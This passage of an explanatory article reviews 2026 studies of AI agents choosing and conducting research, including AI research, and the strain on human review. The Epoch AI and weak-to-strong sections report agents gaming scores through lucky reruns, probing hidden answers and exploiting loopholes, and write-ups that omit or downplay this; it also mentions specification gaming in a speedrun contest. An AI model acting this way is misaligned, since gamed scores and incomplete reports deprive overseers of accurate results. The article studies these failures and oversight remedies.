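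Even so, a sentence or two can clearly change an agent's topic from caches to drinking water. This makes the unpublished prompts in Anthropic's enzyme search more important, because a short hint could have largely determined the agent's choice.

### Five runs with nothing filtered out

Fujimura then froze the system and reported five consecutive runs, all of which produced a paper without human research advice. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours on each draft, including 33 to 72 minutes choosing the question.

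One paper examined whether satellite data can reveal a year's change in US tree cover. Another examined how much published weather forecasts reveal about the chance that several places will pass a temperature limit together. A third covered how to sample Swiss farmland to track crop diversity, and the last two concerned maps of US wetlands. Two of the five main results were negative. In the Swiss study, returning to the same locations beat sampling new ones, but predicting "no change" did better than either. A team free to choose its best output would probably have left some of these out.

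The agents considered 77 questions. By Fujimura's count, every one concerned society or the environment, including 17 on the environment, 14 on disasters and water, 12 on food and farming, and only three on cultural heritage. The agents discarded most of them for reasons covered by the six checks. Some needed a technology the agent could not get, some had no public record to check answers against, some had answers that followed from a definition, and others were too close to earlier work. In the last run, the agent dropped the second-highest-scoring question, whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it could not download the software.

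All five runs listed AlphaEarth, which condenses satellite images of each patch of land into a short list of numbers, and four of the five papers used it. The checks probably explain much of this, since few recent technologies have both public outputs and public records to test the outputs against. The rules meant to keep the agent honest also pushed it towards what is easy to measure, another case of the McNamara fallacy.

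The AI critic raised 119 points across the five runs, and the agents adopted 89 of them at least in part. The critic never changed which question an agent chose, but it improved the studies. For the Swiss paper, it got the agent to test its estimates against farmers' own declarations instead of a map that would have had the same errors as the estimates. The reviewer reproduced every number in the drafts and found problems mainly in their interpretation. The most serious was in the second wetlands paper, which attributed an improvement to satellite data, even though scrambled data had produced an equally large one. The agent corrected the claim.

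Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed the five final papers twice. Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 out of 10, and it rated all five papers good enough for a workshop. Muse's scores averaged 4.1, and it rated workshop quality "yes" in three of its ten reviews and "borderline" in the rest. Neither rated any paper clearly good enough for a leading venue. Both gave good scores for correctness and poor ones for novelty and generality, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they rated the answer to the paper's question partly predictable from the design.

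AI reviewers may be too generous. Lu and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer on conference papers newer than its training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66%, the same as for human committees. But it accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, while the corresponding figure in an earlier experiment with two human committees was 17%. Fujimura's reviewers are newer models and may be stricter. Nobody has compared their scores with people's yet, but a human evaluation is planned.

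The paper also warrants caution because Fujimura is its only author, and Claude drafted it from the project's records under Fujimura's direction. The pre-registered plan was to run the system five times and exclude an earlier pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura counted the pilot as the first run and cancelled the last one. The change probably matters little, since the paper discloses it and the pilot used the same instructions and models, but pre-registration is meant to prevent researchers from changing the plan after seeing results.

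Fujimura concludes that the weakest point is still choosing a question whose answer matters, and the low novelty scores support this. The six checks are good at removing questions that are impossible, trivial or already answered. Only the sixth tests whether anyone needs the answer, and the agent never consulted anyone about that.

### Twelve models with similar ideas

All five of those runs used the same research model, so they don't show whether using several models would bring more variety. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* tests this with twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Bisht and colleagues gave every model the text of 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 in biology, and asked ten times per paper for one new hypothesis that went beyond it. They also set an easier task with a definite answer,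 working out a paper's hypothesis from a summary of its experiments. The two tasks produced 24,480 hypotheses.

To compare them, the researchers used software that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

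| Pairs of new hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Asking another company's model therefore added only slightly more variety than asking the same model again. A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains, from 1 if all ten hypotheses are the same to 10 if they are completely unrelated. Ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9 in materials science and 2.6 in biology, while ten from ten different models scored 3.6 and 3.1.

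These figures show that the models resemble one another, but not that they are less varied than scientists, because nobody gave the same task to people. Ten biologists who read the same paper might well pick the same obvious next step, particularly if, like the models, they had to base it on a gap the paper identified. The models also couldn't see their earlier answers, so they had no chance to avoid repeating themselves. Embeddings are also a crude measure of similarity. "This drug speeds up healing" and "this drug slows down healing" would probably score as very similar, though they predict opposite experimental results.

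Bisht and colleagues suspect the cause is the last stage of training, in which models learn to give answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to like what is familiar. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't include versions of the models from before that stage, and all twelve models had learned from much the same literature, which could also explain the result.

Whatever the cause, a funder who buys suggestions from ten AI companies will not get ten different research programmes. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes one attempted remedy, a prompt that tells each agent to study the leaders of its field, adopt a research taste like one of theirs and keep to it after failed experiments. This might keep agents working on different questions for longer, although models that know the same history may choose the same leaders to imitate.

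### Breakthroughs of 2025 and questions for 2026

If agents choose similar questions, it matters whether experts would choose the same ones. In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models vote on the top breakthroughs of 2025 and the top scientific questions for 2026. Six models, three American and three Chinese, proposed 600 candidates for each list and voted to keep 100. A panel of 30 graduate students and 70 AI agents cut these to 30. Ten professors and 30 AI agents then cast ten votes each to choose the finalists, and a professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's.

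The study compares the votes of people and AI only for the field of artificial intelligence. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of votes,

d(P, Q) = √(½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M)).

*P* is each candidate's share of the votes from people, *Q* is each candidate's share of the votes from AI, and *M* is the average of the two. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The distance is 0 if both groups split their votes the same way.

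In the final round, the score was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI agrees well with experts about past achievements but less well about what to study next. But in the earlier round with graduate students, the order was reversed, with 0.394 for breakthroughs and 0.370 for questions. The conclusion therefore depends on the votes of ten professors in one field.

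A rough calculation suggests that two panels of ten voters with identical preferences would still end up about 0.2 apart by chance. The professors and the agents therefore agreed about breakthroughs as closely as the method could measure. Their disagreement about questions is larger than chance would usually produce, so it is probably real.

The gap between the professors and the agents is clear in their votes on how to build evaluation standards that capture AI's real-world reliability. Seven of the ten professors voted for this question and none of the 30 agents did, although the average question got ten votes from the agents. But GPT-5 played all 30 agents, each with a different invented background, so their unanimity is better understood as one model's leaning than as the view of 30 voters.

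That leaning is not clearly an error. A model can read what people wrote about the breakthroughs of 2025, but nobody can yet look up which questions of 2026 will matter. The professors may have seen a need that the model missed, perhaps because they deal with unreliable tests in their own work. They may also have voted for what would help their own laboratories. Zhao and colleagues suspect that experts also disagree more with one another about future questions, but they don't report how far apart two groups of professors would be. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the AI differs from the professors more than another group of professors would.

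When agents and people disagree about which questions are worth researching, one way to settle it is to wait and see what the field does. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with the research people later published, and finds that proposals that depart from that research tend to be weaker ideas rather than good ones the field overlooked. But part of the disagreement may be about what people want from AI, such as whether they value reliability over new abilities. That choice would belong to the people affected even if the agents were perfectly informed.

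### How AutoDiscovery scores surprise

A model asked which questions are important may repeat other people's opinions. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, uses a different signal. A user supplies a dataset but no question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data, and measures how much the result changes the model's own answers.

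Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, define the score as follows. They ask the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true and count the "yes" answers, *k*₁. Then they show it the test result, ask *n* more times and count again, *k*₂. The counts give two curves, each showing how likely the model considers every possible degree of support between 0 and 1:

before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

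after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

surprise = D_KL(after ‖ before)

The surprise score is zero unless the model's average belief crosses 50%. Suppose the model answers "yes" eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten afterwards. Its average belief falls from 75% to 45%, and the score is about 2.4. If it instead answers "yes" four times afterwards, the average falls only to 59% and the score is zero. The rule is strict because the second average also includes the first ten answers. A hypothesis that the model affirmed ten times out of ten counts as a surprise only if all ten later answers are "no".

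AutoDiscovery then builds on its findings in a branching search, much as a Go program explores moves. It runs more tests on branches that have already produced surprises but keeps returning to neglected ones. With 500 tests on each of 21 datasets, from biology to economics, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. These surprises more often contradicted hypotheses the model had rated likely than supported ones it had rated unlikely.

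The researchers also asked people with graduate training in science or engineering to rate more than 500 of the hypotheses, with three people rating each one. These raters were surprised by about 67% of the findings that AutoDiscovery identified as surprising. The figure was 11% when the search instead rewarded findings that the model called surprising when asked directly. This suggests that a change in a model's answers is much better evidence of what will surprise people than the model's description of its own reaction.

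Raters did not value these findings more than those from other search methods, however. They found 73% interesting and 79% useful, compared with 73% to 80% for the other methods. Agarwal and colleagues infer that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search. They may be right, since a question that people usually answer "yes" does little to separate good findings from bad ones. But a simpler explanation, that surprising results are no more important than others, also fits the ratings.

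Experience since then supports the simpler explanation. Ai2 opened the system to researchers in February 2026, and *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (Ai2, 2026) reports that they had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May. Its users included cancer researchers in Seattle. *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (Ai2, 2026) reports that some hypotheses looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until experts added their knowledge. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder, one of the system's creators, says today's systems can't reliably tell an interesting result from one that is trivial, implausible or already understood.

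This problem is worse because mistakes are often surprising. If 400 of 500 hypotheses describe relationships that don't exist, a test with the usual 5% error rate will still support about 20 of them, and a search for surprises will favour those 20. A finding caused by a mistyped column of patients' ages would also score well. Anyone who uses such a system should retest its best findings on data it has not used.

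### Can systems trained on existing work devise new concepts?

So far the agents have chosen questions that use existing concepts. In the Asimov Press essay *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta argues that this results from their training. Most systems learn by reducing their errors on data with predefined categories. They become very good at predicting within those categories, but the biggest advances in science replace the categories.

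The essay's best example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. Like most doctors then, Farr blamed bad air, and the deaths did cluster in low-lying districts where bad air was thought to collect. But those districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths even better without finding the cause.

Einstein's theory of special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory, in which an invisible medium carried light, at first explained the measurements about equally well. Rewarding a system only for prediction would not have favored Einstein's theory, which proved better because it was simpler and led to results nobody had been looking for, including the equivalence of mass and energy. Djajadikerta fears "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists lose the ability to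 ask new kinds of question.

Bisht and colleagues make a similar argument about evidence that contradicts the literature. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the crystal pattern Dan Shechtman saw in 1982, which had a symmetry that textbooks described as impossible. But many of Shechtman's colleagues rejected it too, and he didn't receive the Nobel Prize until 29 years later. Human scientists also learn from existing work, so the argument needs evidence that AI does worse.

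The best evidence so far comes from a study of 936 agents that worked in human-run laboratories for 12 weeks, mostly on AI. People set broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of recent human preprints. The agents' papers scored higher for rigour and clarity and covered a similar range of topics, but without human direction they clustered around small models and minor variations on existing tests.

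This supports a weaker claim than Djajadikerta's, that agents produce new concepts less often than people do, not that they are unable to. If 89% of ordinary preprints pass, the standard for "new" is far below relativity, and one in five of the agents' papers met it. The ratings for novelty and significance also came from language models reading the text, so they have the weaknesses of such judges.

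In a large 2024 experiment, reviewers judged language models' research ideas more novel than human experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible. But an idea can seem novel because nobody has tried to make it work. When researchers later carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared, as Fujimura recounts.

The other experiments are a poorer test than they look, because their designs rule out new concepts. AutoDiscovery's instructions limit it to the dataset it receives and columns it can derive from that data. Given Farr's records, it could have tested any combination of elevation, air and deaths, but not the source of each household's water unless someone had recorded it. Fujimura's fourth check favours questions whose answers can be tested against an existing public record, which a new concept may not have yet. These limits make the results easier to verify, but they also mean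 that low novelty scores may be due as much to the rules as to the models.

Mathematics is the most favourable field for AI, because a proof can introduce any object that can be defined. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture applied existing theory in an unexpected place. This went beyond prediction, but it did not produce a new theory like Maxwell's or Einstein's.

People who build these systems are cautious too. Lu and colleagues consider it unclear how far AI can produce ideas that resemble "great conceptual leaps". *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes agents that conceived, ran and wrote up a psychology experiment with 288 people, and did the same for two more studies, but it lists creative theory development as still needing work.

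A fairer test would give an agent records like Farr's and let it request one more kind of data, to see whether it chooses more air samples or the source of the water. Researchers would have to invent the disease, since every model's training data already covers cholera.

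## AI agents doing research on AI

Oversight matters more when agents do research on AI than when they study a subject like Swiss farmland, where a dull question leads to one dull paper. Companies use the results of AI research to build the next models, which then do more of the research. A flaw in a new training method could therefore affect all the work those models do, including in biology and mathematics. Models have already begun to help build other models on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI said that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped to train a smaller one and saved its researchers several weeks.

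The process could end in what AI companies call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company has not reached that point, and Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers were not on the web. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked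 on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well, though. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed crashes on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

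The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped each one as soon as a test failed. Because they tried their most ambitious idea first, they were left with the least interesting one. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could exist, which Viet Nguyen, a co-author, called "a huge leap".

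AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws. The agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Because both papers were poor, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good, so these results don't show that AI can already judge research better than it can do it.

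Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, produced most of the same failures, although that agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days. The study did not give a graduate student the same six days, so it compares the agents with specialists who had worked for months.

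### Two tests by Epoch AI

Epoch AI gave agents the more definite goal of inventing a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

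Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for the method making training much slower and excluded changes that broke the rules. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 reached 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that a lucky one would raise the score. The reruns were deliberate, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or already existed. People had to check every result, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

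Two newer models didn't fully solve the task, even though they had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of SDPO that it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several bad results. Having the right idea was not enough, so some of what looks like poor taste may be poor execution.

The test is harsher than it looks, though. SDPO became the standard because it had worked, but most human ideas for new training methods fail, and a typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues also mention that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its 2% may understate what the company's internal models can do.

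Epoch AI also tested models on its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and applied the standards it sets for employees. In the October round, the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but a report can get most things right and still be unusable.

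As in the other tests, the models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan to let agents select which results people see. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

### Anthropic's test of the next step

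Anthropic tested single decisions, whereas the tests above all judged finished work. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude had investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Staff found 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a wrong direction, from which the session later recovered. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

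Anthropic tested nine models, from the old Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. With 129 cases, chance could easily shift either score by eight points. The rise is probably real, since every model was tested on the same cases, but its size is uncertain.

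The cases were ones in which the researcher had chosen badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the test only to compare models with one another. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share *b* of all decisions are like the bad ones and the rest are like the strong ones. The model would then win more than half of all comparisons only if

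0.64*b* + 0.20(1 − *b*) > 0.5,

which means that *b* must be above 68%. Researchers would have to go astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions before it made sense to hand all of them to Mythos Preview. This is rough, because most real decisions are neither clearly bad nor clearly strong.

The 20% figure also shows that the judge did not simply favour Claude, but it doesn't rule out hindsight bias. A judge with access to the outcome will tend to prefer the researcher's step if it succeeded and any other step if it led nowhere, which would produce roughly the pattern Anthropic found. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so they might have led to detours too. Anthropic could run both steps in a random sample of cases and ask researchers to compare the results without telling them who suggested which step.

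### Why progress has sped up anyway

Despite these failures, Anthropic is improving its AI faster than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, so without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

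The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly use Claude as an assistant, and that people remain in control of the research. Kirgis and colleagues studied AI working without people. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments quickly can save a researcher weeks, even if it would accomplish nothing useful in that time on its own.

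The estimate also draws on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which measures tasks that are easy to check. METR warns that the index may exaggerate improvement. The years used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. In quick polls, staff gave a far higher figure for their own productivity, up to 12 times what it would have been without AI, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. One person's faster work also does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

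Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But their outside access led them to conclude, unlike Anthropic, that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

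### Nine agents and a score that people chose

Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers is a good example of what agents can do when people specify the task well. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the well-known problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People would face the same problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

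The score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The score is the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and a ceiling that the student closes. The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

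People had chosen the problem, the score, the data and a different, vague starting direction for each agent. These directions were the most useful human contribution to the method. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly. More detailed guidance made things worse, whether people prescribed a fixed workflow or Claude listed specific ideas in advance.

The score needed far more human attention, because the agents kept finding ways to raise it without solving the problem:

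- On mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it could ignore the teacher.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- Some changed a single answer, watched whether the score went up, and so worked out the hidden correct answers.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting how often agents could check their score helped only when the limit was as low as about ten checks in hundreds of hours. Epoch AI's agents, which also had a number to raise, behaved similarly. Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had to satisfy reviewers, found no significant cheating of this kind. A few experiments can't establish the cause, but agents seem to do both their best work and their worst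 cheating when success is measured by a number.

People then checked whether the agents' ideas worked elsewhere. The best one, developed for judging chat replies, also worked for mathematics and coding, while another worked for mathematics but not coding. The researchers also tried one of the leading ideas on a full-sized Claude model with the company's own training system, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the idea badly. A reader who saw only the 0.97 score would not have known about this weaker result.

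### A lasting gap or a closing one

The failures of 2026 could mean that AI lacks a kind of judgement that better models won't supply, or just that current models haven't acquired that judgement yet. Most available trends point upwards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's internal research tasks on their own.

| Work | Earlier result | Later result | Who judged it |
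|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Claude |
| Better next step than a researcher's detour | 51% (Opus 4.5) | 64% (Mythos Preview) | Claude |
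| Making training code run faster | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | Timing and correctness checks |
| Epoch AI's own work, best Claude model | 65% (Fable 5.1) | 82% (Fable 5.2) | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI's own work, best OpenAI model | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Epoch AI |

The most striking gain is on the task with the clearest criterion. Epoch AI's results are more mixed, and the two rounds were only weeks apart. None of these measures covers a whole project like those Kirgis and colleagues set, in which an agent has to notice after two days that its approach is hopeless and start again. They plan to repeat their test with newer models on more papers, and those results should be better evidence of judgement than further gains on short tasks.

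There are also some signs that agents are becoming more original. *AutoDiscovery* and similar systems search within limits that people set. But a post on the forum LessWrong, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a contest to train an image-recognition model as quickly as possible, in which Fable introduced new ideas, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had mostly trimmed the existing training schedule. As the title indicates, Fable was also the best at exploiting the rules.

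Anthropic argues that agents could speed up AI research a great deal without ever having good research taste, because big conceptual advances arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste at all, or only enough variety and a reliable way to measure results.

The second argument is weaker because somebody still has to decide what to measure, and the researchers' own agents showed how badly a poor measure can fail. METR's estimate supports the first argument, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the progress in leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. The gap in judgement will slow progress if that share is large, but if it is small, people could keep all the decisions about direction and still find the field moving faster than they can follow.

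It seems safest to assume that the gap is real today and likely to shrink, at least for choosing the next step in an investigation. The gap is a reason for human control while AI cannot yet make that choice well enough. It doesn't affect the decision about which abilities an AI company should build, because that depends on what the people who will live with those systems want.

### When people are left only to approve

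At Anthropic, human work is already shifting towards review. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems, and checking that code has become a bottleneck. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

As agents speed up the rest of a research project, people come under pressure to spend less time on review. In a made-up example, setting the direction takes 5% of a project's time, checking takes 15%, and agents make the other 80% almost instant. The project then goes five times as fast, and better agents can't speed it up any further. If people halve the time they spend checking, it goes eight times as fast. A company in a race would therefore gain more from skimming the results than from any improvement in its agents. Its staff would still sign off on every experiment, but they might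 no longer be able to explain what they had approved.

Wen and colleagues say they can still understand their agents' ideas, and that checking an idea takes much less time than thinking of one. They expect this to change if companies reward agents only for results. As a remedy, they propose "legibility training", which would teach agents to produce work that people can follow, but they have not tried it. The training would also need a careful test, because an agent rewarded for explanations that people find clear could learn to write convincing explanations of methods that work for some other reason. Asking readers to predict what the method will do in a new case would be a better test than asking whether they understood it.

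Their other remedy is easier to apply. Before anyone adopts an idea, people can test it on entirely new datasets that the agents have never seen. This would catch many of the tricks that raised the score without solving the problem. It would not reveal a side effect that nobody thought to measure, such as a model becoming more willing to hide mistakes after training that also improves its answers.

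Machines can do part of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. This is useful, but the reviewer would still have missed most of those bugs, and it may overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the code if both come from the same family.

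Outsiders can also check the companies. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up their research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports giving outside evaluators deep access but defends the redactions in METR's report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Letting a regulator see the full evidence in confidence would allow outside scrutiny without revealing anything to competitors.

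Slowing down would give the people inside a company more time to think, which none of these measures does. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Dario Amodei called on the industry in September to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. A company could also limit the pace of its own research by letting agents start a new round of experiments only after a named person has explained the results of the last one to a colleague who didn't work on it. This rule would slow the company down more as the agents improved, so competitors would probably have to accept it too for it to last.

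## Checking more research than people can read

Requiring a person to understand a result before agents build on it works only if someone has time to read the result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that many run to over 100 pages. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems in the release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

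A day later the company withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error. The 17 papers make up 2.4% of the total, but the overall error rate is unknown because nobody had read most of the rest.

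Formal proofs cover less than half of the results. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and Infobae gave about the same figure on 29 November. Some of the other results also depend on one another. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which no one had confirmed at that point.

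Even finding the papers worth reading takes time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in his area, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. The writing varied too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some papers as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

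### Google DeepMind's validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) described the general problem three months before the release. Drawing on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, it divides research into having ideas, searching for the best candidate and validating it. Agents have made the first two much easier, but validation still depends on laboratories, where cells grow no faster than before. Once a laboratory is full, more ideas don't produce more tested results, so new ideas help only if they are better than those already in the queue.

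Mathematicians can check proofs by computer, but people still have to absorb them. Thang Luong, who led work on the proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion".

Google DeepMind asks funders to expand existing laboratories and rent out time in them to researchers who want to test computational predictions. It also wants public money for automated laboratories, which the US National Science Foundation has begun to support with $100 million. Where no single institution can afford such a laboratory, it wants access to be shared. The company sells agents and is building automated laboratories, so it would benefit from some of this spending. But its argument about the bottleneck doesn't depend on that interest. Long before agents arrived, the replication project in cancer biology had shown how slow laboratory checks are.

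One proposal for journals and funders is clearer disclosure of AI use. Researchers could attach "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind the main insight. Reviewers could also use agents openly, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors. The cards would be easy to read, but researchers would choose what to include, so a card could describe a successful run accurately and leave out 30 runs that failed.

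### A control room for 103 papers

When there are too many papers to read, software can help people decide where to look. Rikathi Pal and Klaus Mueller of Stony Brook University built such a tool and describe it in their 2026 paper, *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*. They tried it on the first 103 papers from FARS, a research system that ran for more than 417 hours from February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours.

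Each paper already had a score and a written review from PaperReview.ai, an AI reviewer. The tool turns the papers, scores and reviews into linked charts. A map places papers on similar subjects close together, and other charts show the scores, the most common criticisms, which criticisms tend to occur together, and how topics and faults change over time.

A scientist looking for weak papers would start with the chart of scores. About 76% of the papers scored between 5 and 6, and most of the others scored lower. The scientist would then compare the criticisms of papers below 5 with those of the rest. The low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and too little statistical testing. The charts by date and by research field show where such faults persist. The scientist would then use a map of novelty against review score to find unusual papers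 with poor reviews. These might contain a good idea badly tested or plain nonsense, so a person has to read them.

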